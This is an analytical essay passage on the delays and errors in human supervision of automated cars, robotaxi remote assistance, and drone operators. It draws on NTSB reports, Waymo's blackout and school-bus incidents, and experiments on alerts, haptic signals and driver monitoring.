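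The NTSB attributed the distraction in both crashes to overreliance on the automation. In San Antonio, its evidence was that the driver understood the system, had ignored the road for long periods and barely looked up between them. As in Tempe, this shows that the driver checked the road too little, but not that trust in the automation was the reason, since people also look at navigation screens while driving manually. The NTSB also cited studies of real driving in which people looked away for longer with Level 2 automation than without it. These studies make overreliance a more plausible explanation for drivers in general, but they don't show why this driver looked away.

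Both drivers crashed into a stopped vehicle that they had not recognised, although it had been in view for several seconds. A US rule adopted in 2024 addresses this kind of silent failure by requiring most new cars to have automatic emergency braking from September 2029. The system must prevent collisions with stationary vehicles at up to 62 mph and at least activate at up to 90 mph, including at night. The rule would not require it to prevent the impact at the speeds of these two crashes. But the NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph that began braking 146 feet from the obstacle would hit it at about 39 mph, a speed at which serious injury is far less likely.

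## Robotaxis that call a remote assistant

A robotaxi has no driver who can take over, so when its software has low confidence in what to do, it requests help from a remote assistant, who works in an office, perhaps on another continent. The assistant gives advice, but the vehicle still controls its own steering and braking.

When a robotaxi calls for help, nobody has to watch for trouble, because its message identifies the car and the problem. This removes recognition delay in principle, but the software must first detect the problem, and the assistant must then make sense of an unfamiliar street within seconds.

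In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts questioned seven American companies about their use of remote assistants. All seven employ them. Most rule out remote driving altogether, but Tesla's staff may steer a car directly at up to 10 mph when everything else has failed. Interiano (2026) says in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks should stay safe even if no assistant answers, for example by pulling off the freeway.

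### From question to answer

Ryan McNamara, head of operations at Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi fleet, described the company's procedure in a letter to Markey. Suppose a Waymo car comes up behind a van stopped in its lane with its hazard lights on. The van may be about to move or unloading for half an hour. The car's software sends a request to a remote assistant, sometimes even when it could proceed without help, and continues driving or waiting in the meantime.

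Waymo's system assigns the request to a free agent with the right certification. The agent has not been following this car, and may have been helping one in another city ten seconds earlier. She looks at its camera images, reads the question, and either answers it or suggests a path round the van. The car checks the suggestion against its sensor data, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one example Waymo published, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. The agent then returns to the pool to wait for the next request from any car.

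McNamara says the cars resolve the "vast majority" of their questions before an agent replies, for instance because the van drives off.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. About half of the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The fleet has grown since then, and a recall in November 2026 covered 4,488 cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). With the same number of agents on duty, each would serve 64 cars, but Waymo may well have hired more.

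Forty-three cars is far beyond the two to twelve that researchers have estimated one person can supervise. It is feasible because the agents do not watch. If each answer takes 30 seconds of an agent's time (an assumed figure), all 3,000 cars are on the road and the agents never rest, each car can have a question answered once every

$$\frac{3{,}000 \times 30}{70} \approx 1{,}286 \text{ seconds}$$

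or about 21 minutes. Keeping the agents' utilization at 70% would stretch this to about 31 minutes. The arrangement therefore depends on the cars seldom needing answers, and on their not all needing them at once.

### Network latency and human delay

Much of the public argument has been about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and agent. Waymo reports a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected figures from the other companies and criticised how much the figures varied.

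| Company | Usual one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Not given |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Not reported |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not reported |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given |
| Waymo | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 ms |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. An assistant whose car brakes for itself can tolerate more delay than a remote driver, who needs a current picture to steer and brake.

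Human delay is much longer than network delay. Suppose a robotaxi's request takes 0.15 seconds to reach Michigan. Finding a free agent takes another second, the agent takes seven seconds to understand the scene and reply, and the reply takes 0.15 seconds to travel back. The network accounts for 0.3 of the 8.3 seconds. Moving the agent to the Philippines would add 0.2 seconds, but if the agent took one more second to understand the scene, that would add five times as much.

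The agent's answer also goes out of date while she thinks. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about ten metres in those seven seconds, but less than half a metre while the signals travel. If the agent decides at first glance and then spends several seconds drawing a path, the street may no longer match what she saw.

Markey had asked for the average and longest times before a person begins to deal with a request. McNamara replied that latency does not include the time to assign, review and answer a request, and that the average total is "a matter of seconds". He did not give the longest time. As with drivers' takeover times, the average can be a few seconds even when a few waits last many minutes, and many waits that long had occurred two months earlier.

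### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco. Over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve the car in person. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One or more delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

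Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog and delayed responses.

Some assumed numbers show how quickly a backlog forms. If 1,500 cars each send one question at the same moment, and each answer takes 30 seconds, the work amounts to 45,000 seconds. Seventy agents need about 11 minutes to get through it:

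$$\frac{1{,}500 \times 30}{70} \approx 643 \text{ seconds}$$

A car waits about five minutes on average before an agent looks at its question. This estimate is optimistic because the 70 agents served every city, not only San Francisco, and the count dates from two months after the blackout.

A single wave of questions would have cleared in 11 minutes, and the disruption lasted much longer. A likely reason is that a car with an answer soon reached another dark intersection. Suppose that each car drives for $D$ seconds between questions. With $N$ cars, $A$ agents and an interaction time of $IT$, the wait for each answer settles at

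$$W = \frac{N \times IT}{A} - IT - D$$

as long as this is above zero. If the cars drive for two minutes between questions, each one waits 493 seconds, or more than eight minutes, at every stop, and the backlog never clears. Doubling the number of agents would cut the wait to just under three minutes. If the cars instead asked at only one intersection in five, so that they drove for ten minutes between questions, the wait would fall to 13 seconds with no extra staff.

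Waymo chose the second approach and gave its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark intersections "more decisively". Based on these numbers, that was the more effective remedy, but it lets the software make a decision that Waymo had earlier thought worth checking with a person.

Most of the waiting was therefore queue delay. The cars had requested help, but the agents were too busy to give it and would have faced the same backlog even with perfect situation awareness.

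That conclusion relies on Waymo's own account, and the company declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic. Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, listed several possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The blackout might have cut the cars' wireless connection, the cars might have rejected everything the agents suggested, or a poor system for sorting and assigning requests might have made the delays spiral. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering one car's request would not have helped until someone freed the car in front. The 63 retrievals suggest that at least some of the cars needed more than an agent's confirmation.

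Loss of awareness may still have mattered in the worst cases. With 70 agents each finishing a question every 30 seconds, one becomes free about every 0.4 seconds. An agent could have picked up a request from a car blocking an ambulance almost at once if it had gone to the front of the queue. But somebody had to know the request was urgent to put it there, and an agent can't tell from a car's question about a dark traffic light that an ambulance is stuck behind the car. The people on the street knew, but Waymo was also slow to answer its hotline for first responders. City officials said one response took almost an hour. The company has since set up a form of triage and given its hotline staff more training.

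### A wrong answer in Austin

Three weeks later, a remote assistant answered a Waymo car's request, but no answer would have been better. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. Texas law requires traffic in both directions to stop.

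An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its stop arms out. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle went past, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and a vehicle behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

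The car had stopped on its own, and its question directed the agent to the right feature of the scene, so there was no recognition delay of the usual kind. The agent gave a definite answer, but it was wrong. In Endsley's terms, this may have been a failure of perception, if the agent did not see the lights and stop arms, or of comprehension, if the agent saw them but misjudged what they meant. The agent may also have misread the question or pressed the wrong button.

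The NTSB has not said which explanation is right, and its preliminary account does not determine a probable cause. Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or saw an outdated picture. Neither seems a likely cause. Waymo accepts Philippine licences for staff in the Philippines, but this agent was in Michigan. Several vehicles had passed the stopped bus before the agent replied, so a picture a fraction of a second old should still have shown the signals. A much longer video delay could have misled the agent, but nobody has reported one.

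Other explanations are just as speculative. A flashing light is dark in some frames of a video, so a quick look could miss it. The agent may also have seen other drivers going past the bus and concluded that there was no reason to stop. If agents get this question mostly about parked buses, they may also come to expect a "no" and miss the rare exception, as viewers of the short driving clips missed rare hazards.

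The event also tests the companies' main defence that their cars reject unsafe advice. A car can use its own sensors to check a suggested path for obstacles such as a cyclist, but it has much less information for checking an answer about something it was unsure of.

A calculation shows how much weight one answer deserves. Suppose that the car's software puts the chance that the signals are active at 90%, and that agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the odds that the signals are active are

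$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.02}{0.98} \approx 0.18$$

which corresponds to a probability of about 16%. That is too high for a car to drive past children boarding a bus. A second "No" from another agent would reduce it to about 0.4%, provided that the two agents made their mistakes independently. If both were looking at the same poor picture, the second opinion would add little. The car could also simply have stayed where it was until the bus moved off, at the cost of perhaps a minute.

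Austin's schools had reported other Waymo cars passing stopped buses, but most of those cases should not be blamed on agents without evidence. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a software defect that made cars stop for a school bus and then set off again too early. Waymo says it had corrected the software by 17 November 2025. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began to examine whether the correction had worked. Most of the incidents reported to NHTSA happened after the correction date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

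### The assistants' working day

Unlike the bored operators in Hart's four-hour watches, a remote assistant can daydream between requests without missing anything, because an alert accompanies each request. Boredom could still slow the response. Some of Hart's participants took many seconds to click a blinking button, although they were allowed to use their phones at the time.

The companies try to prevent this. Waymo bans personal devices from its operations floor, and May Mobility keeps them out of reach and blocks general web browsing. Shifts last 12 hours at Aurora, typically nine at Waymo, and seven and three quarters at May Mobility, which gives a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. None of the companies offers evidence that its arrangement keeps people alert, so the differences probably reflect staffing needs as much as research.

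Understanding the scene is the harder part of the job. Drivers who resume control after reading a newspaper still know where they were going. Cummings and Mitchell's operators had to reorient themselves whenever they turned to another drone, but they supervised the same four throughout. A Waymo agent has not been keeping track of the car, so she does not know that it has just left a diversion, or that it sent the same question a minute ago, unless the display shows this.

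Experiments on supervising several vehicles can't be used to judge how serious this is, because most of them tested a different job. In the suburban monitoring experiment, people watched the vehicles but did not intervene, whereas a remote assistant intervenes when called, without having monitored the vehicle beforehand. Crandall and Cummings's maze experiment is closer, since alerts called people to vehicles that needed help, but its participants also had to plan for the whole team of vehicles, which a Waymo agent does not. A better test would show people short scenes, each with a question, vary how long they had to look and how often the right answer was "yes", and count the mistakes.

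Waymo has data of this kind. McNamara says the company measures agents' correctness and handling time, reviews samples of their work and withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, but his letter does not give an error rate. Measuring handling time gives agents a reason to answer quickly, so a low average time would be reassuring only alongside the share of answers that were correct.

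### The companies' defence and the rules

Waymo argues that remote assistance is a minor support to a car that is safe without it. It reports 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers over its first 127 million driverless miles. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, confirmed in 2025 that its remote assistance programme follows a best practice written by an industry consortium. The crash record is good evidence that the whole system, including the remote agents, seldom injures people seriously, but it is poor evidence about delay, because a stalled car, like those in San Francisco, can hold up an ambulance without crashing.

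All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles ask for help. That number matters a great deal for predicting queues, because the number of requests that need an answer, multiplied by the time each takes, determines how many agents a city needs during a power cut. McNamara argues that the raw number of requests is not material because the cars resolve most of them alone, which is a fair objection to using it to measure how autonomous a car is. In March 2026 Waymo also declined to give San Francisco's supervisors the ratio of remote staff to cars, although it had published both numbers two weeks earlier.

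Smith questions whether such cars deserve their classification. Waymo calls its system Level 4 on the SAE scale, meaning the car handles failures itself and needs no human to take over. Smith accepts this if the car keeps moving safely or reaches a safe state while it waits for advice. If it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better description. He has pressed for the SAE standard to define the minimum for a safe stop. The cars that stalled in San Francisco's traffic lanes hit nobody, but by his test they count against Waymo's claim.

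No federal standard governs how remote assistants work, according to Markey's office, which wants policymakers to set safety benchmarks before the companies expand further. California requires training for remote staff, and its law AB 1777 sets out how companies must communicate with first responders and keep their cars away from emergency scenes. NHTSA attached training and reporting conditions when it gave Zoox an exemption for its purpose-built robotaxi.

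Markey's report focuses mainly on latency, licences and overseas staff, none of which clearly caused the problems in San Francisco or Austin. A limit on latency would not have shortened the queue during the blackout. Rules on how quickly a company must answer during a citywide emergency and how often its agents must answer correctly would address these problems more directly.

### Cars that do not ask

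If a robotaxi's software detects that something is wrong, it can call a remote assistant, so no person has to notice the problem first. If the software misses the problem, it sends no request, and no assistant is watching the car who could notice it instead. For example, the Uber car in Tempe detected Elaine Herzberg but mostly predicted that she would stay out of its way.

A few such cases can add more delay than all the others combined. Suppose that software reports 99% of problems immediately, and that the other 1% go unreported for ten minutes until a passenger or a police officer calls. The average recognition delay is then six seconds, all of it from that 1%. Engineers can make the software request help at a lower level of uncertainty, but it then sends more unnecessary requests, which lengthen the queue for assistance.

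Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones in this way in the spring of 2026. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that six cars in Phoenix did not recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to Waymo, some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, while others gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The cars would be unlikely to request help in either case, because software can choose the wrong priority without detecting any uncertainty.

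Waymo's remedy included better recognition of construction zones and more use of information about planned closures, which does not depend on a car's cameras. Waymo also added "more Remote Assistance capability" for cars that had already entered a zone. That could reduce the time a car spends among construction workers, but it would not prevent the car from entering.

The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) says that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes, and that three more cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 9 November. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) dates those three incidents to 5 November, but the recall filing puts them after the update.

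On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told KQED that "recurring incursions" into active construction zones posed an imminent hazard (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). He also cited a car that appeared to try to get round a police traffic break, in which patrol cars weave across the lanes to slow traffic. Waymo told Paoletto (2026) that the Route 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries (*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company also suspended freeway rides in other states.

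These reasons do not include remote assistance. Potter reports that before lifting the restriction, the DMV wants proof that the driving system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV therefore issued the order because of how the cars drove, and the order is not evidence that agents answered late or wrongly. Waymo's logs could show whether any of the cars sent a question first. At the traffic break, a police officer on the road dealt with the car by swerving in front of it until it slowed down.

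## Tests of alerts, touch signals and operator monitoring

When a vehicle's software misses a problem, a person can find it only by looking, and someone who is bored, busy or trusting of the software may look late. Researchers and carmakers have tried to regain people's attention sooner or to signal them through another sense. Very few of their tests measured how long people took to notice a problem.

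### Chimes that prompt a check

The second-best performer in Hart's four-hour watches ignored his screen for long periods but kept turning back to it. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tested whether a sound could get other people to keep returning to their screens too. Such a sound can reduce the delay before an operator looks at the screen, but it can't help an operator who looks and misunderstands what is there.

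Nine MIT students each supervised four simulated vehicles in two four-hour sessions on different days. In one session they heard doorbell-like chimes through wireless headphones. The chimes became more and less frequent in a preset cycle, regardless of what the operator or the vehicles were doing.

The chimes made no significant difference to performance, workload or attention, and the average score was slightly worse with them. One reason is that these students had little need for reminders, since they were distracted only 12% of the time, compared with 44% in Hart's experiment. Some said the chimes confused them because they were already working with the interface and did not understand why the system was prompting them.

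Chimes save less time when the operator is already attentive. By the earlier formula for absences, if an operator is distracted 44% of the time, in five-minute stretches, a new problem waits 66 seconds on average. Chimes that split those stretches into one-minute ones would cut the wait by 53 seconds. For an operator distracted 12% of the time, the average wait is 18 seconds, and the chimes would cut it by 14.

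The researchers saw a possible benefit for the most distracted participant. He was the only one who paid significantly more attention when the chimes were more frequent, and he scored above the group average with chimes and below it without them. But his own score was lower with the chimes, so the group's average must have dropped by even more. The session with chimes was his first, so inexperience may have lowered his score.

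The result for his attention is weak evidence too. If chimes had no effect on anybody, nine separate tests at the usual 5% level would still produce at least one significant result 37% of the time. Mkrtchyan and colleagues wanted to repeat the experiment with people who find it hard to concentrate. They also suggested basing the alerts on the operator's behaviour or the state of the mission, to avoid alerting people who are already watching.

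### Signals through the skin

A vibration can carry more information than a chime, such as where a problem is or what kind it is. This could shorten the operator's search for the problem and reduce the work of understanding it. A vibration also leaves the eyes and ears free.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, tested a vest with 40 small vibrating motors on 18 students and research staff. Each trial began with about ten uneventful seconds in a simulated self-driving car or drone. A sound then announced a hazard, and up to three other vehicles approached the participant's. A one-second vibration on the back showed each vehicle's direction. For the drone, a vibration on the chest or stomach also showed whether the other aircraft was above or below. Participants pressed a key when they were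 ready to report how many vehicles were coming, from where and in what order.

Every participant worked with the screens alone, with the vest while the screens were off, and with both. After each trial, they rated their awareness with the SART questionnaire and their workload with another.

| Information | Awareness, car | Awareness, drone | Workload, car | Workload, drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
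| Screens only | 21.28 | 15.98 | 4.74 | 5.44 |
| Vest only | 23.69 | 21.52 | 4.64 | 5.53 |
| Screens and vest | 25.45 | 21.52 | 4.81 | 5.79 |

Awareness ratings were significantly higher with the vest, whether or not the screens were on, and workload did not change significantly (p = 0.460). However, people who could see nothing rated their awareness higher than those who could see the traffic, which casts doubt on the ratings. SART's score for understanding also includes ratings of the quantity and quality of information, so an extra source of information can raise the score even if nobody notices a hazard sooner.

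Wang and colleagues analysed only the ratings. They could have obtained better evidence by checking whether participants' reports located the hazards correctly and by analysing the key-press times that the software recorded. Even those times would have missed part of the recognition delay, because the opening sound had already alerted all participants that something was wrong.

The vest also takes time to deliver its signal. In the drone trials, the other aircraft started about 50 metres away and approached at 15 metres per second, so they arrived in about 3.3 seconds. Three one-second vibrations in a row take up nearly all of that time. The clearest evidence that touch speeds up responses still comes from the experiments on takeover requests, in which people responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a light alone. Wang and colleagues also cite research that found a trade-off between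 quick reactions and stable steering when the driver's seat vibrated.

### Fewer looks at the road

In *Buzz Buzz*, Pandey (2021) tested touch signals on students playing the phone game Fruit Ninja in front of a screen that showed a self-driving car's journey. Half of them wore an armband with two vibrating devices and had learned five vibration patterns, which stood for an accident, a traffic jam, roadworks, an animal on the road and a closed road. The armband vibrated 25 seconds before the car reached each of these hazards.

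Pandey analysed data from 134 people, who identified an average of 4.33 of the five situations with the armband and 3.25 without it. Their game scores did not differ significantly, so the signals apparently did not distract them. The result shows that people can learn a touch code and use it while busy. It is weaker evidence about awareness, because a pattern that means "road closed" gives people the answer when they are asked what lies ahead. Pandey also asked about perception, comprehension and projection separately, and the armband's advantage was significant for only one or two of the five situations at each level. People did worst on roadworks, probably because its pattern felt like the one for an animal.

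Over about 16 minutes of driving, people who wore the armband looked up at the road 36 times on average, or once every 26 seconds, while those without it looked up 134 times, or once every 7 seconds. Nobody had to take over from the car, so the experiment did not measure response times.

If these looks were evenly spaced, a problem that the car did not signal would go unseen for an average of about 13 seconds with the armband and 3.6 seconds without it. If people understood every vibration immediately, the armband would shorten the average delay as long as the car signalled more than 73% of problems. But the problems it failed to signal, which are the ones where a person is most needed, would go unseen nearly four times as long as without the armband.

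Professional drone pilots also came to rely on warnings when they had too much to watch. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave six of them a headset that displayed a miniature three-dimensional model of the site, with sounds for important events. The pilots could keep track of the situation while supervising five to ten simulated drones. With more, up to the maximum of 15, they shifted to reacting to exceptions. That may be the only practical way to supervise so many drones, but the operator then depends on the software to recognise an exception.

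### Estimating awareness from the body

A system that knew when its operator had lost track could send a prompt only then. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, tried to estimate awareness without asking the operator anything. (The second author is Tristan Endsley, not Mica Endsley.)

Thirty-one people performed tasks in a flight simulation similar to the one in the 1993 gauge experiment, with a joystick, fuel pumps, dials and radio messages. Sensors recorded the brain's electrical activity (EEG), blood oxygen in the front of the brain, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance. The researchers froze the simulation about every two minutes and asked 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of awareness. They built statistical models that predicted the scores on these questions from the signals.

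They measured accuracy on trials that they had kept out of the model-building, using

$$Q^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y$ is a participant's actual score, $\hat{y}$ the predicted score and $\bar{y}$ the average score. A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.

| Level of awareness | One model using all signals | Separate models for six sensors, combined | EEG and eye movements only |
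|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Comprehension | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Projection | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| All three together | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The signals clearly contain some information about awareness. When the researchers shuffled the scores at random and rebuilt the models 50 times, none of the shuffled versions did as well. But even the best result, 0.48, means the typical error was only about 28% smaller than it would be from always predicting the average.

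These figures also do not show how well the method works on new people, because every participant contributed trials to both building and testing the models. Smith and colleagues left out one person at a time when deciding which models to discard as unreliable, but they did not report accuracy for people whose trials were not used to build the model.

Averaging the scores may have inflated the results further. To reduce noise, they averaged each score with those of the trials before and after it, so neighbouring scores shared two thirds of their answers. A score in the test data could therefore overlap heavily with one used to train the model. Shuffling the scores separates these neighbours, so the comparison with models trained on shuffled scores cannot rule out this problem.

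The averaging also limits how much the method can shorten a delay. Each score covers about six minutes, but the drifting survey drone needed help within five. An overall score would not show which drone the operator had overlooked, either. At most, the software could use it to detect that she was generally losing track, and then simplify the display or take over a task.

A live system would need to work for a new operator, perhaps after calibration. It would also have to clean the signals as they arrived, whereas the researchers used the whole recording to remove the effects of eye and muscle movements from the EEG. It would need more convenient sensors, since the EEG electrodes often took the longest to fit and are easily disturbed by movement. Smith and colleagues say nobody yet knows how accurate the estimates must be to help, and they leave testing a system that responds to the estimates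 for future work.

### Checking hands and eyes

Carmakers already monitor drivers with simpler sensors. A sensor in the steering column detects the small force of a hand on the wheel, and some cars instead detect the touch of a hand on the rim. Neither sensor detects whether the driver is looking at the road. A camera facing the driver can estimate this from head and eye position, and can also detect closed eyes. If the driver's hands are off the wheel or eyes are off the road for too long, the car shows a message, then sounds an alert, and may finally slow down or switch the automation off. The monitoring and alerts are meant to shorten the time before a driver looks at the road.

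After the fatal crash in San Antonio, the NTSB found that Ford's BlueCruise restarted its timer for looking away from the road whenever the driver glanced back, however briefly. If a car allows five seconds of looking away and restarts the timer after a 0.3-second glance at the road, a driver can look away 94% of the time without an alert. The NTSB wants cars to add up short glances away from the road instead.

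The San Antonio driver looked away so much that a limit of ten seconds of looking away in any thirty would have triggered an alert at least five seconds before impact. But he had already received two alerts in that half minute, so a third might have prompted only another glance.

A better timer would still measure only where the driver is looking. Some drivers on Volvo's test track watched the obstacle and still hit it, and no gaze camera could have distinguished them from drivers who were about to brake. *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (2026) points out that high workload, stress and reduced readiness may have no distinctive visible sign. Heartbeat and skin conductance can add information about these states, but they cannot show whether a driver has understood that a car ahead has stopped.

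### Tesla's recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars because its checks on drivers might not prevent misuse of Autosteer, the steering part of its Autopilot system. The recall followed an investigation NHTSA opened in 2021 into 11 incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles. Tesla said in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) that it did not agree with the regulator's analysis but would issue a software update to settle the matter.

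The update made visual alerts larger on some models. It also made Autopilot check drivers more closely just after they switched it on and when they approached traffic lights or stop signs away from highways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost the use of Autopilot for a week. Tesla also offered a setting that made it more obvious when the car had stopped steering.

NHTSA began examining in April 2024 whether the update was adequate. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes of cars that already had it:

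| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| Car hit a vehicle, object or person ahead | 9 |
| Car lost grip on a slippery road | 6 |
| Driver accidentally cancelled the steering but not the cruise control | 5 |

The five crashes in the last row involve a form of late recognition in which drivers may not realise that they are now steering. The new setting addressed this problem, but it was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could switch it off again, even while the car was moving. When NHTSA's testers obscured the camera inside the car, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.

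Twenty crashes show that the update did not prevent every crash. Determining whether it reduced their number requires the distance driven with and without the update, which NHTSA asked Tesla to supply week by week. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result. In September 2026, a Democratic member of Congress urged the agency to act against the misuse of Tesla's systems by sleeping drivers, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

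### What drivers learn from reminders

Reminders change what drivers do, though not always in the intended way. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) observed 14 people who were new to partial automation and drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The drivers covered over 12,000 miles with Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. According to The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024), they responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel.

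Three seconds is the time to satisfy the car, not the time to notice a hazard. A driver can nudge the wheel without looking up from a phone. Many of the participants learned how long the car waited between reminders and responded in time to prevent a stronger warning. Some used this skill to carry on with whatever was distracting them, as IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports. (IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is an American research group funded by insurers.)

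Mueller nevertheless called escalating reminders that use several senses "very effective in getting drivers to change their behavior", in a statement quoted by Teslarati. Drivers in the study responded quickly and avoided escalation, which supports her view. But every participant received reminders, so the study cannot show how much more distracted they would have been without them.

*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) studied the use of Volvo's Pilot Assist over four weeks. All three groups were more distracted with the system than without it, and one was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout the month. The groups had different versions of the software, but according to IIHS, the researchers could not attribute the differences in behaviour to the software changes. Reminders have not made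 drivers with partial automation as attentive as those without it, at least over a few weeks.

### False alarms

A steering sensor can't distinguish a driver who is watching the road with a light hand on the wheel from one who is reading. The watchful driver therefore gets reminders too, and learns to respond by nudging the wheel rather than looking at the road.

Any monitor of awareness will have this problem, because most people are aware most of the time. Suppose that an operator has lost track for 5% of the time, and that a monitor checks her at regular intervals. It detects 80% of her lapses and wrongly reports a lapse in 20% of the checks when she is fully aware. The share of its alerts that are correct is

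$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.2} \approx 17\%$$

Five alerts in six would interrupt her for nothing, much as the chimes interrupted Mkrtchyan's attentive students.

In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton, for most participants, the share of alarms they responded to was about the same as the share that were true. Ignoring some alarms may be sensible if few are real and each response takes time from other work, but some real alarms then get no response. Others get a late response, because an operator who expects a false alarm will finish what she is doing first.

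A more sensitive alarm can therefore lengthen the delay it was meant to shorten. In the earlier survey drone example, the position error climbed from 3 metres at 10:00:40 to 30 metres at 10:01:30. If it climbed steadily, an alarm set at 10 metres would sound at 10:00:53, 37 seconds sooner than one set at 30. But suppose that hills also push the error above 10 metres twenty times a day, for up to 20 seconds each time. An operator who has learned from these brief alarms to spend another minute on her current task before checking would look at 10:01:53. With the less sensitive alarm, which she trusts and answers at once, she would have looked at 10:01:30, 23 seconds earlier.

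The designer could make the alarm wait until the error had stayed above 10 metres for 25 seconds. It would then sound at 10:01:18, and the hills would not trigger it. Uber's pause before braking served the same purpose in Tempe, but it began only 1.2 seconds before impact.
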